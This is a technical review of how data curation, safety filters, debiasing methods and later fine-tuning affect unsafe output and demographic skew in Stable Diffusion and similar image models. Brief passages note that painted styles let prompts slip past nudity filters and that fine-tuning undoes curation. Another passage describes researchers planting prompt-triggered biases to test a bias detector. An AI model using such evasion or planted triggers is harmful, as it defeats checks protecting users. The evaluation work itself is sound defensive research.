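Recaptioning training images could weaken the link a model learns between a job and a gender if the new captions state the gender. But a captioning model that mentions gender only when it seems unusual for the job would repeat the pattern that Seshadri and colleagues found in web captions, and one that labels every surgeon a man would add errors. People who fine-tune a model also have to decide whether to state gender when they caption their own pictures.

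*i1* crops pictures to a square before captioning them, because a caption of the full picture may describe something the crop removes. For example, if the crop removes a woman and leaves a man, the caption could still say "woman". These three studies measured picture quality and how well pictures matched their prompts, so they don't show whether recaptioning reduces demographic skew.

### Stable Diffusion from version 1.5 to XL

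Stability AI said it had filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, so comparing successive versions of the model is a natural test of curation. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL.

The safety test used 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. Each version generated ten pictures per prompt, and the test counted how many the Stable Diffusion safety filter flagged. The bias test used 50 generated pictures for each of ten occupations and ten descriptions, such as "poor person". Two classifiers labelled the gender and race of each face, and people settled the disagreements. The gender score was how far the share of men was from one half. The table converts the average score into the average share of the majority gender.

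| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | English part of LAION | LAION-5B with an adult-content filter | Undisclosed |
| Denoiser parameters | 860 million | 860 million | 2.6 billion |
| Pictures flagged as unsafe | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Majority gender, occupations | 91.7% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Majority gender, descriptions | 89.1% | 85.7% | 91.1% |
| Racial skew, occupations (0 to 0.278) | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.166 |
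| Racial skew, descriptions (0 to 0.278) | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.154 |

Unsafe pictures became about half as common. The improvement was mostly in sexual content, which dominated the prompts. Wu and colleagues inspected pictures in the other categories, such as violent and hateful imagery, and found similar levels in all three versions. The figures may slightly overstate the newer models' improvement, because 400 of the prompts came from collections where an existing picture had already been flagged. Version 2.1 still drew nudes when a prompt named certain artists, once even when it asked for clothes. XL drew clothed figures for these prompts. For 19 of 21 prompts with explicit sexual words, XL's pictures were safe but only partly matched the request.

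Gender skew did not improve. In XL, eight of the ten occupations produced only one gender, compared with two in version 1.5. But ten occupations is a small sample, and one of them, cook, went from 55% to 100% men, which accounts for about 60% of the rise in the average gap. Gupta and Brown, with 20 occupations, found almost the same average gap in version 1.5 and version 3 Medium. Together, the two studies are better evidence that updates failed to reduce gender skew than that they steadily increased it.

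The average scores for race barely changed, but they measure only how uneven the groups are, not which group a stereotype falls on. For "illegal person", most faces looked Latino in version 1.5 (90%), Black in version 2.1 (63%) and Asian in XL (67%). For "poor person", the largest group changed from Black to Asian. Almost none of the faces for either description looked white in any version. The two race classifiers agreed on only 56% of pictures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain changes this large. An update can therefore move a harmful association from one group to another while leaving the average score almost unchanged.

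### Why the data can't take all the credit or blame

Version 2.1 had a new text encoder as well as filtered data. XL changed the encoder again, tripled the size of the denoiser and used undisclosed training data. Wu and colleagues suspect that this data included more stereotyped pictures of Asian people, but nobody outside the company can check. Some of XL's improvements may also come from following prompts more accurately. The older versions kept producing images of poverty when the prompt described an African and his "fancy house", while XL often produced a well-dressed man and a good house.

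The change from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 fits the pattern OpenAI described. Across all 20 prompts in Wu and colleagues' results, the average share of men rose from about 57% to 65%, with increases for 13 prompts and decreases for four. Results for "emotional person" went from 87% women to 82% men. A filter for sexual images could have caused this shift if it removed more images of women than of men, but so could the new text encoder. In XL, the average share of men fell back to about 61%.

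### Experiments that change only the data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity for unsafe images by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly on different data. Most of the training images were generated by other image models. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts for unsafe content.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of output |
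|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues included the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in a training set of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Training for twice as long with the proportion held fixed made almost no difference.

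Even after every training picture flagged by any of four classifiers was removed, 13.6% of the model's output was unsafe, probably because the model could combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, which shows that a new encoder can change a model's safety without any change to the training pictures.

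The amount of nudity and sexual content in generated images closely followed the amount in the training data, but the amount of hateful imagery did not. Removing hateful images from the training data may therefore do little to stop a model from generating them on request. However, Friedrich and colleagues filtered the data based on the images, so their result gives little evidence of what would happen if the hateful captions that Birhane and colleagues found were removed.

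They also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. This seems to contradict the improvement within Stable Diffusion, but Wu and colleagues used mostly sexual prompts. In the newer test, nudity stayed flat while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Developers may have filtered sexual images but not other categories. More capable models may also draw what an unsafe prompt requests more convincingly.

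These results don't directly apply to demographic skew. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data contained, whereas skew does appear on those prompts. Friedrich and colleagues also didn't measure who appeared in the pictures. A comparable test for skew would involve training the same model separately on several versions of a collection, with different shares of women and men in each occupation. For race and ethnicity, Girrbach and colleagues list controlled tests with rebalanced data as future work.

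### The cost of removing pictures

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they removed only about 1% of the original collection. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger cut. It treated the 131 dog categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as safe and the other 869 categories as stand-ins for forbidden content. A model trained only on dogs scored 10.72 on a common measure of image quality, where lower is better, and one trained on everything scored 7.92. The second model had evidently also learned about things like lighting and composition from the non-dog pictures.

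An alternative is to train on everything but keep the forbidden knowledge in a detachable part of the network. For a picture of a rifle on sand, one branch receives the words "an assault rifle" and a shared branch receives "a dark object resting on sand". Deleting the first branch after training gave a quality score of 8.35. A classifier then never recognised the forbidden objects in the output, whereas it recognised them 67% of the time with an ordinary model trained on everything. A developer could delete the branch before publishing the weights. The approach suits objects that nobody should generate, but not demographic skew, which developers can't prevent by withholding knowledge.

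### After release

A user who wants the removed content can fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Fine-tuning can also accidentally undo some of the benefit of curation. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the model trained on the most unsafe pictures, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. They suggest that the added realism made unsafe requests succeed more often.

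Outsiders can check a developer's curation only if they can see the data. Researchers found both the hateful captions and the abuse images in LAION because its data was open, and the second discovery led LAION to clean the collection. No one outside Stability AI can inspect XL's training data, so a buyer or regulator who wants to know whether its filter removed more images of women than of men would have to rely on the company's own account.

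## Tests of safety filters and debiasing methods

After training a model, a developer can still filter its images, steer generation or change the weights. In published tests, filters recognise most sexual images but do much worse on hateful ones, and they can't correct demographic skew. Some debiasing methods cut gender skew by more than half, mainly in older versions of Stable Diffusion. Others barely changed it when independent researchers tested them.

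### The filter shipped with Stable Diffusion

The safety filter in Stable Diffusion's software compares each finished picture with 20 concepts, such as "nude", "sex" and "porn", according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It uses CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers and blocks the picture if that list is too close to the one stored for any concept. The filter covers only sexual content, one of the 11 kinds of unsafe image in OpenAI's content policy.

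A filter like this judges each picture separately, so it can't tell that 93 of the last 100 chief executives were men. It can even add a skew of its own. Suppose a model draws women in a share $p$ of its pictures, and the filter wrongly blocks a share $b_w$ of the women and $b_m$ of the men. The share of women among the pictures that get through is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-b_w)}{p\,(1-b_w) + (1-p)(1-b_m)}$$

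If the filter wrongly blocks images of women and men at the same rate, the share of women stays the same ($p' = p$). If half the generated images show women and half show men, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of the images of women but 2% of the images of men, women make up about 48% of what the user sees.

Some indirect evidence suggests that nudity classifiers flag women more often than men. The filter that OpenAI used on DALL-E 2's training data reduced mentions of women in the captions more than mentions of men, but this could also be because the web sexualises women more often. A direct test would compare how often a classifier flags harmless pictures of women and of men in similar clothes.

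### How accurate the classifiers are

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from LAION-5B and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand. They scored each classifier by combining its precision $P$, the share of its alarms that are correct, with its recall $R$, the share of unsafe images it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

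A perfect classifier scores 1. The table compares the Stable Diffusion filter with GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answers questions about images, and Q16, a small classifier that researchers often use.

| Classifier | Content | Images from the web | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4V | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
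| GPT-4V | Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

Q16 missed 31% of hateful images overall and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both let through 58 hateful images, some of which showed swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature. The scores also depend on the share of unsafe images in a test. The reported error rates imply that only about one in six images in the hate category was hateful, and with so few, even a modest rate of false alarms lowers the score.

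Some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as hate, since the policy's definition includes "negative stereotypes" and the labellers agreed only moderately on which images were unsafe. Under that definition, stereotyped depictions fall into one of the categories where classifiers perform worst.

AI-generated images are harder for several classifiers to judge, partly because of their style. Filters trained on ordinary web images often missed nudity that looked like a painting. Qu and colleagues repainted a small set of unsafe images as oil paintings, and three classifiers generally detected fewer of them as the style became stronger. Stable Diffusion users can ask for such a style in the prompt, so they may get past the filter without meaning to.

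### Fair Diffusion: steering each picture

Fair Diffusion steers each image towards a randomly chosen group during generation, without changing the model's weights. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, first audited the training data, CLIP and the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CLIP to find 1.83 million LAION-5B images of about 150 occupations. In these images, women were the majority in 64 occupations and men in 86. The model's output was further from an even split than these images in 56% of the occupations, though the way the researchers selected the images may account for some of that gap.

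In a test of how CLIP encodes images, photographs of men lay closer to pictures of engineering, and photographs of women lay closer to pictures of caregiving. The effect looked much stronger when the test compared white men with Black women, but that comparison used only three photographs per group. The test is also indirect evidence about where Stable Diffusion's bias comes from, because Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder.

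To correct the output, the method adds a term $\gamma$ to the usual guided noise estimate $\tilde\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde\varepsilon_{\text{fair}} = \tilde\varepsilon + \gamma$$

For the prompt "a firefighter", it works as follows:

1. A lookup table lists "firefighter" as a word to correct and supplies two phrases, "female person" and "male person".
2. The program picks one of the phrases at random, with equal probability or with any other odds the user sets.
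3. At each step, the denoiser makes extra noise estimates for both phrases. The program pushes the picture towards the chosen phrase and away from the other, and a threshold limits where the push applies.

The two extra estimates roughly double the computation per picture. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each occupation. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations with more women in the data and for those with more men. Results still varied between occupations. "Dishwasher" was especially hard to correct because the model tends to draw the machine rather than a person.

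They also steered age, and their three age groups appeared about equally often. The word "non-binary" worked poorly as a steering phrase, apparently because the model had learned little about it. They show the effect on picture quality mainly through examples, in which the pose and background change little. Stronger steering changes the person's gender more reliably but also alters more of the rest of the picture.

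### FairImagen: removing gender from the encoded prompt

A prompt such as "a nurse" doesn't state a gender, but its encoding still carries an association with women. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, try to remove that association before the denoiser sees the prompt. They encode a small set of prompts that state a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the encodings of different groups differ. They then choose a projection matrix $P$ that keeps as much of the encodings' other variation as possible:

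$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert^2$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the encodings vary overall, and $B$ holds the group directions. The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method removes them. For a new prompt, the program replaces the encoding $e$ with $PP^\top e$. Removing gender alone tended to produce androgynous people, so the program then adds back a random amount of "male" or "female".

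Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations and 12 pictures of each. Their gender score is 1 for an even split and 0 if every picture shows the same gender. It rose from 0.167 to 0.56, so the majority gender's share fell from about 92% to 72%. If the researchers scored each occupation separately, even a perfectly balanced model would average only about 0.77, because a sample of 12 pictures is often uneven by chance. The race score, which covers five groups, rose from 0.193 to 0.389.

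Correcting gender bias slightly reduced how well pictures matched their prompts, from 0.785 to 0.771 on one measure, and their quality, from 0.574 to 0.541 on another. Correcting gender and race bias together also made backgrounds and styles less consistent.

Fu and colleagues got better results from a much simpler approach, naming women in half the prompts and men in the other half. The gender score was 0.732, and picture quality was slightly higher than without any correction. They treat this as an upper bound because somebody had to write the prompts by hand, but for gender a program could insert the words, as some hosted services do. Asking the model to "avoid gender bias" scored much lower, at 0.292.

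### CLIP guidance: checking the picture as it forms

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the encoded prompt repeatedly while the picture forms. The program makes a rough preview for each seed, and CLIP ranks the previews from most male-looking to most female-looking. It assigns one half of the ranking to men and the other half to women, then starts generating the real pictures. Partway through, it estimates what the finished picture $\hat x_0$ will look like by subtracting all the remaining noise at once:

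$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the original picture is left at step $t$. CLIP compares the estimate with "a male person", "a female person" and the original prompt. The program then slightly adjusts the encoded prompt so that the picture moves towards its assigned gender but still shows the profession, and repeats this over the following steps.

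The program makes most of its adjustments between 10% and 50% of the way through generation. Before that, the estimate contains too much noise for CLIP to evaluate. The early steps settle the figure's overall shape, so when Kim, Kim and Baik adjusted the encoding later, mainly details changed.

They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on six professions, with 100 pictures of each, and repeated the test five times. Their imbalance score, where zero is perfect balance, fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. But each picture took 37 seconds instead of 3, and peak memory rose from 3.6 GB to 9.9 GB, more than an 8 GB gaming card has. The ranking also needs a batch of pictures, so it is of little use to someone who makes only one.

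### Editing the weights with a formula

A developer can also calculate new weights without any training. In Stable Diffusion, the encoded prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, where matrices convert each word's encoding into numbers that influence parts of the picture. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) changed only these matrices to debias 35 professions, erase 100 artistic styles and reduce sexual content.

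*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such edits as least-squares problems, which have an exact solution. For Unified Concept Editing, the problem is

$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in K} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

$W_0$ is the old matrix and $W$ the new one. The sum over $E$ makes each edited word act like a replacement $c_i^*$, while the sum over $K$ keeps other chosen words as they were. The last term also limits side effects and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, ensures the calculation has a solution. To debias "doctor", the replacement is the encoding of "doctor" plus some amount of "male" and "female". The program generates pictures, measures the shares of men and women in them, and adjusts those amounts.

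The formula also shows how an edit spreads to other words. With one edited word $c$ and no preserved ones, the solution changes the matrix's output for any other word $c'$ by

$$(W - W_0)\,c' = \frac{c \cdot c'}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; W_0\,(c^* - c)$$

A word whose encoding is close to that of "doctor", such as "surgeon", therefore gets much of the same correction, while an unrelated word gets almost none. This helps with jobs that nobody listed, but the correction for doctors may be too large or too small for surgeons, or even in the wrong direction if the model draws them differently. A developer can keep the correction from affecting "surgeon" by adding it to the list of preserved words, but this also preserves any skew in how the model draws surgeons.

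The calculation is quick, and according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it applies to any model with these cross-attention matrices. Two other research teams found that the method does little to reduce gender imbalance, though both were promoting rival methods and may not have found the best settings for this one. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024), the average gap between the shares of women and men in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. Kim, Kim and Baik found that gender imbalance in version 2.1 rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90, while racial imbalance fell from 0.63 to 0.50.

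### Retraining towards a chosen distribution

Shen and colleagues instead fine-tune the model until its pictures match a distribution that somebody has specified. The ordinary training loss can't do this, because it compares the model's noise estimates with existing pictures and says nothing about the mix of people across many new ones. Their loss works on a batch of newly generated pictures:

1. The model generates several pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a man or a woman.
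2. The program draws a set of target labels from the chosen distribution, such as half men and half women.
3. It matches labels to pictures so that the total change is as small as possible.
4. Training moves each picture towards its label, while extra terms keep it similar to the original model's picture and keep the face realistic.

In step 3, if $p_i$ is the classifier's output for picture $i$ and $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the target labels, the program looks for the ordering $\sigma$ that minimises

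$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - u_{\sigma_i} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the classifier gives six pictures of doctors a 97%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 80% and 10% probability of showing a man. The smallest change that gives an even split is to keep the last picture as a woman and change the 80% and 90% pictures to show women. The actual method averages over many random draws of labels and ignores pictures whose label is too uncertain.

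Training on finished pictures is difficult because each one results from about 20 successive denoising steps. When Shen and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every weight through all these steps, the values grew so large that training made no progress in 1,000 rounds. They solved the problem by treating the input to each step as fixed.

The researchers trained an adapter on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 occupations, and tested it on 50 others. The gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which means the majority gender's share fell from about 84% to 62%. With 60 pictures per prompt, a balanced model would still show a gap of about 0.10 by chance. When they corrected gender and race together, the gender gap fell to 0.16 and the racial gap fell from 0.42 to 0.09. A measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.39.

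The correction worked less well on prompts that people had written in their own words. On 40 such prompts from a LAION collection, the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the racial gap only from 0.39 to 0.30. Correcting for race alone didn't reduce the gender gap, which was 0.74 after training, slightly larger than before.

Shen and colleagues got almost the same result for gender by training just five "soft tokens", made-up words that the program puts in front of every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these tokens amount to 3,840 numbers, and they reduced the gap to 0.24. Since such a small change removed most of the skew, the model was probably already able to draw women in these jobs, and a small change could also bring the skew back.

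Training the denoiser as well as the text encoder reduced the gap further, to 0.17, but part of that reduction may not be real. In tests that changed the denoiser, skin texture sometimes got worse, and the classifier labelled some people as one gender when they looked like the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the prompt or the text encoder first. When they corrected occupations, sports and personal descriptions together, the model also drew more people who blended male and female features.

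### The methods side by side

Kim, Kim and Baik compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same six professions. The last column shows how well the pictures matched the prompts in the gender test, where higher is better.

| Method | Gender imbalance | Racial imbalance | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 | 29.31 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 | 28.79 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.78 | 0.44 | 28.91 |
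| Shen and colleagues' retraining | 0.38 | 0.20 | 29.34 |
| CLIP guidance | 0.09 | 0.14 | 28.68 |

Retraining and CLIP guidance clearly did best, though CLIP guidance is the researchers' own method. The figures without any correction are less certain because the paper gives identical figures for version 2.1 with a different prompt, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake.

The result for Fair Diffusion contradicts its inventors' finding that the typical occupation ended up near an even split. Different prompts or settings could explain the discrepancy, since the inventors had found that the choice of steering phrases clearly mattered. Users who install the method with someone else's settings could therefore believe they have corrected a skew that remains, unless they count the people in their own pictures.

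All these tests also measure balance at a fixed guidance scale, usually 7 or 7.5. The *Stay Fair!* experiments showed that changing the scale can shift that balance again, even after an edit.

### Biases that nobody named in advance

The methods above correct only the groups that somebody lists. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) is meant to find biases automatically. From a few pictures for each prompt, a vision-language model lists traits that appear unusually often and suggests alternatives. If it reports that every doctor wears a bandana, for example, it might suggest a surgical cap. The program then fine-tunes the image generator, using CLIP to reward pictures that show the alternatives. Two of every three training steps use ordinary LAION pictures to preserve the generator's general ability.

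Cai and colleagues tested the system on biases they had planted. They trained 17 versions of a model to add a particular trait when two words appeared together in a prompt, such as a bald head when the prompt contained "president" and "writing". Planting such a bias costs an attacker about $10 to $15. Given ten pictures to examine, the system identified 91.6% of the planted biases.

After correction with AutoDebias, the planted traits appeared in 12% to 20% of pictures on average, compared with 86% to 90% before. The ranges come from three AI judges, whose results sometimes differed widely. For the planted racial bias, one judge found the trait in 6.7% of the corrected pictures and another in 43.3%. After Unified Concept Editing, two judges found the same trait in at least 95% of pictures and the third in 1.7%. Human raters agreed that AutoDebias worked best, but the disagreement between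 the AI judges makes any single percentage from this test unreliable.

The system may also miss ordinary skew. It treats a trait as a bias only if

$$\text{observed share} - \text{expected share} > 0.6$$

If the expected share of men is one half, the difference can never exceed 0.5, so a model that drew only men as doctors would pass. A lower threshold would catch this but also raise more false alarms, because the system checks so few pictures.

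### Who chooses the target

Researchers usually design debiasing methods to produce equal shares of each group. The target share of Black people therefore depends on how many racial groups they use. It would be 33% with Kim, Kim and Baik's three groups, 25% with Shen and colleagues' four, and 20% with FairImagen's five. Shen and colleagues put white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into a single group because their classifiers could not reliably tell them apart, so a set of images could meet their target without including any Latino people.

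Training with a classifier also makes its definition of each group part of the target. Shen and colleagues warn that their classifiers use only faces, which could marginalise people with unusual features, and that fixed categories leave out people who are non-binary or of mixed race. An edit trained this way may give women an equal share of the pictures but make them all resemble the faces that the classifier most readily labels as female.

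The methods also allow targets other than an equal split. Fair Diffusion users can set 70–30 odds, match their own country's labour statistics or deliberately over-represent women in a job. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues argue that temporary over-representation can be worthwhile, for example in advertisements meant to draw attention to discrimination. Users can also make the bias worse with the same setting.

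Shen and colleagues showed that a model can learn an unequal target. They set a target of 25% older people in every occupation, alongside balanced gender and race, and got 24.8% on average. Without an age target, the same correction for gender and race had reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%, so correcting some traits can change others. They had to set the age target within each combination of gender and race because the model could otherwise have met every target separately by generating young white women and old Black men.

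### When balancing is wrong

Some prompts imply a gender or ethnicity without stating it. In February 2024, Google's hosted Gemini model produced images of people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War, and Google stopped the model from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. An open-weight model with a crude debiasing method could make the same mistake on a user's own computer, where the developer couldn't pause it.

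Fu and colleagues tested the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Naming women in half the prompts put more women in these roles, while FairImagen kept the pictures mostly male. They say this is because FairImagen respects the meaning of the prompt. A likelier explanation is that removing the general gender direction leaves the strongest associations between roles and gender in place. If so, FairImagen would also preserve strong stereotypes. Recent models draw mechanics as men 94–100% of the time, so developers can't use the strength of an association to tell whether it reflects historical fact or bias.

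The pope is a clearer example than the medieval smith. Every pope has been a man, but some women worked as smiths in the Middle Ages, so a few women among the pictures of smiths would not be an error. A lookup table can make exceptions for titles and historical periods, but someone has to decide such cases and write the exceptions. An edit to the weights applies to every prompt that resembles the ones it was trained on, including prompts the developer never considered.

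### Which corrections travel with the weights

Only changes to the weights automatically reach people who download a model and run it in other software.

| Method | What it changes | Travels with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Checks finished pictures | No |
| Fair Diffusion | The generation program | No |
| FairImagen | The encoded prompt | No |
| CLIP guidance | The encoded prompt, during generation | No |
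| Shen and colleagues' soft tokens | Text in front of each prompt | No, unless the software adds them |
| Shen and colleagues' adapter | The text encoder | Yes, once merged into the checkpoint |
| Unified Concept Editing | Cross-attention weights | Yes |
| AutoDebias | The model's weights | Yes |

FairImagen's projection is a matrix multiplication, so a developer could in principle multiply it into the weights that receive the encoded prompt, but the random noise FairImagen adds would still need separate code. A developer can also make a steering method the default in the official software, but developers of other image programs would have to add it to theirs. If the method were CLIP guidance, each picture would take about 12 times as long to generate.

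Of the debiasing methods whose effects stay in the released weights, Shen and colleagues' retraining has the best evidence of reducing ordinary gender and racial skew. Their own tests and the comparison by Kim, Kim and Baik both show a large improvement, though only on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Later fine-tuning can weaken such edits. Retraining also lets the developer set the target demographic mix for everyone who keeps the default weights, wherever they live. Shen and colleagues have published their adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but these help only users who find and load them.

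## Experiments on fine-tuning after release

A debiasing edit built into a model's weights reaches everyone who downloads the model, but many of those users train it further. To test whether an edit lasts, researchers apply it, fine-tune the model on harmless, unrelated images, and measure its effect again. In a small test of a debiasing edit, most of the added balance survived. Among edits that erase nudity, violence or weapons, some lost almost none of their effect and others lost most of it.

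### A debiased model after four kinds of fine-tuning

He et al. debiased Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Unified Concept Editing, which recalculates the matrices that feed the prompt into the denoiser. They left Stable Diffusion XL out of this test because the edit often turned its pictures into noise.

The experiments compared the edited model with an unedited copy after fine-tuning both in four ways. Full fine-tuning changed every weight. LoRA trained a small add-on, as did DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. These three methods used 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*, with captions written by a program. The fourth method, DreamBooth, used three to five photographs of each of 30 objects and pets.

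They then generated 30 pictures per model for each of six professions (chief executive, teacher, housekeeper, farmer, lawyer and hairdresser) and used CLIP to label the gender of the people shown. The first two columns of figures below are their averages over the six professions. The last two, calculated from their figures for each profession, show the values' average distance from 0.5.

| Fine-tuning | Unedited model | Edited model | Unedited: distance from 0.5 | Edited: distance from 0.5 |
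|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The paper defines these values as deviations from an even split, with zero as perfect balance. By that definition, the edited model would still be badly skewed, and the edit would have increased the bias for lawyers from 0.45 to 0.52. The values are more likely shares, because the edit brought them close to 0.5 from above and below. Chief executives (0.88) and housekeepers (0.94) both started high, so each value is probably the share of the gender stereotypically linked to the job.

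An average of shares can hide opposite errors. After LoRA, the edited model's shares included 0.24 for teachers and 0.78 for hairdressers, yet the average was 0.49, close to the ideal of 0.5. Measuring each share's distance from 0.5 avoids this problem. By that measure, the edited models were between a third and a half as skewed as unedited models that had gone through the same fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the unedited model on cartoon characters and photographs of backpacks hardly changed its average skew, except perhaps with DoRA. These images apparently had little effect on how the model depicts people in occupations such as lawyer.

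The edit itself reduced the average gap between women and men from 0.58 to 0.09 in He and colleagues' test, but barely narrowed it in Shen and colleagues' test. The six professions in He and colleagues' test may have been on the list that the edit corrected directly, which would make it an easier test than one with new professions.

### How much of the loss could be chance

He and colleagues conclude that all four kinds of fine-tuning degraded the debiasing in all six professions. They measured the size of the change in each share after fine-tuning, which averaged 0.115 for full fine-tuning, DoRA and LoRA, and 0.057 for DreamBooth.

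Two samples of 30 pictures would differ even if they came from the same model. If the true share is $p$ both times and each sample has $n$ independent pictures, the average size of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$, this comes to 0.10. The reported 0.115 is only slightly higher, and DreamBooth's 0.057 is lower. The largest change was for teachers after LoRA, from 0.53 to 0.24. In a table of 24 comparisons, chance would produce at least one change that large about 40% of the time.

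The direction of the changes also gives little support to the claim that fine-tuning reverses the edit. Of the 24 shares, 13 moved back towards the original model's value and 11 moved away from it. In the four professions where the original model was strongly skewed, the edit had shifted the share by an average of 35 percentage points, and fine-tuning shifted it back by about 4.

The distances from 0.5 are better evidence of a loss, as they rose from 0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.14. The starting figure was somewhat low by chance, since even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.07 with 30 pictures per profession. But with full fine-tuning and LoRA, the distances rose more than chance would usually produce. The edit therefore probably lost some of its effect with these two methods, though the shares seem to have scattered in both directions more than they returned to the old stereotypes.

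These estimates all assume 30 independent pictures, but many of the published shares, such as 0.88, can't come from exactly 30. If CLIP labelled more pictures, or if the models started from the same random seeds, chance differences would be smaller and could explain fewer of the reported changes.

The DreamBooth runs may show how much change noise alone can produce. According to the paper's appendix, these runs trained only a new word and kept every weight in the model frozen. If so, prompts for the six professions passed through the same weights before and after training, and any change was noise. The changes averaged 0.06 in the edited model and 0.08 in the unedited one, so the 0.115 for the other methods would be up to about twice the noise. But DreamBooth normally changes the weights, so the appendix's description may be wrong.

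He and colleagues recommend LoRA or DreamBooth to keep an edit, and full fine-tuning or DoRA to remove one. Their debiasing results don't support that distinction for LoRA, which had the same average change as full fine-tuning and left the widest spread between professions. It's also unclear what they trained, because they describe LoRA and DoRA as changing only the text encoder in the main text but describe the text encoder as frozen in the appendix. If only the encoder changed, the edited matrices stayed the same and received different inputs.

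A study would need nearly 400 pictures per profession from each model, and preferably several training runs per method, to reliably detect a shift of 10 percentage points. It should also test fine-tuning on pictures of people at work, because portraits of doctors could damage a debiasing edit more than pictures of *Naruto* characters and pets did.

### When fine-tuning changes who appears

Some fine-tuning with no demographic aim still changes the people in the pictures. Developers and users often train an image generator to score higher on a preference model, which predicts which of several pictures people will like best. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open-weight models on LMArena, a popular site for ranking image generators, have had some training of this kind.

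The bias starts in the human judgements used to train these programs. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. People tended to rank the more attractive of two real photographs higher, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality. Asking for "aesthetic preference" made the effect stronger. When the researchers altered 40 facial traits one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest link to the score in four of the five preference models they tested.

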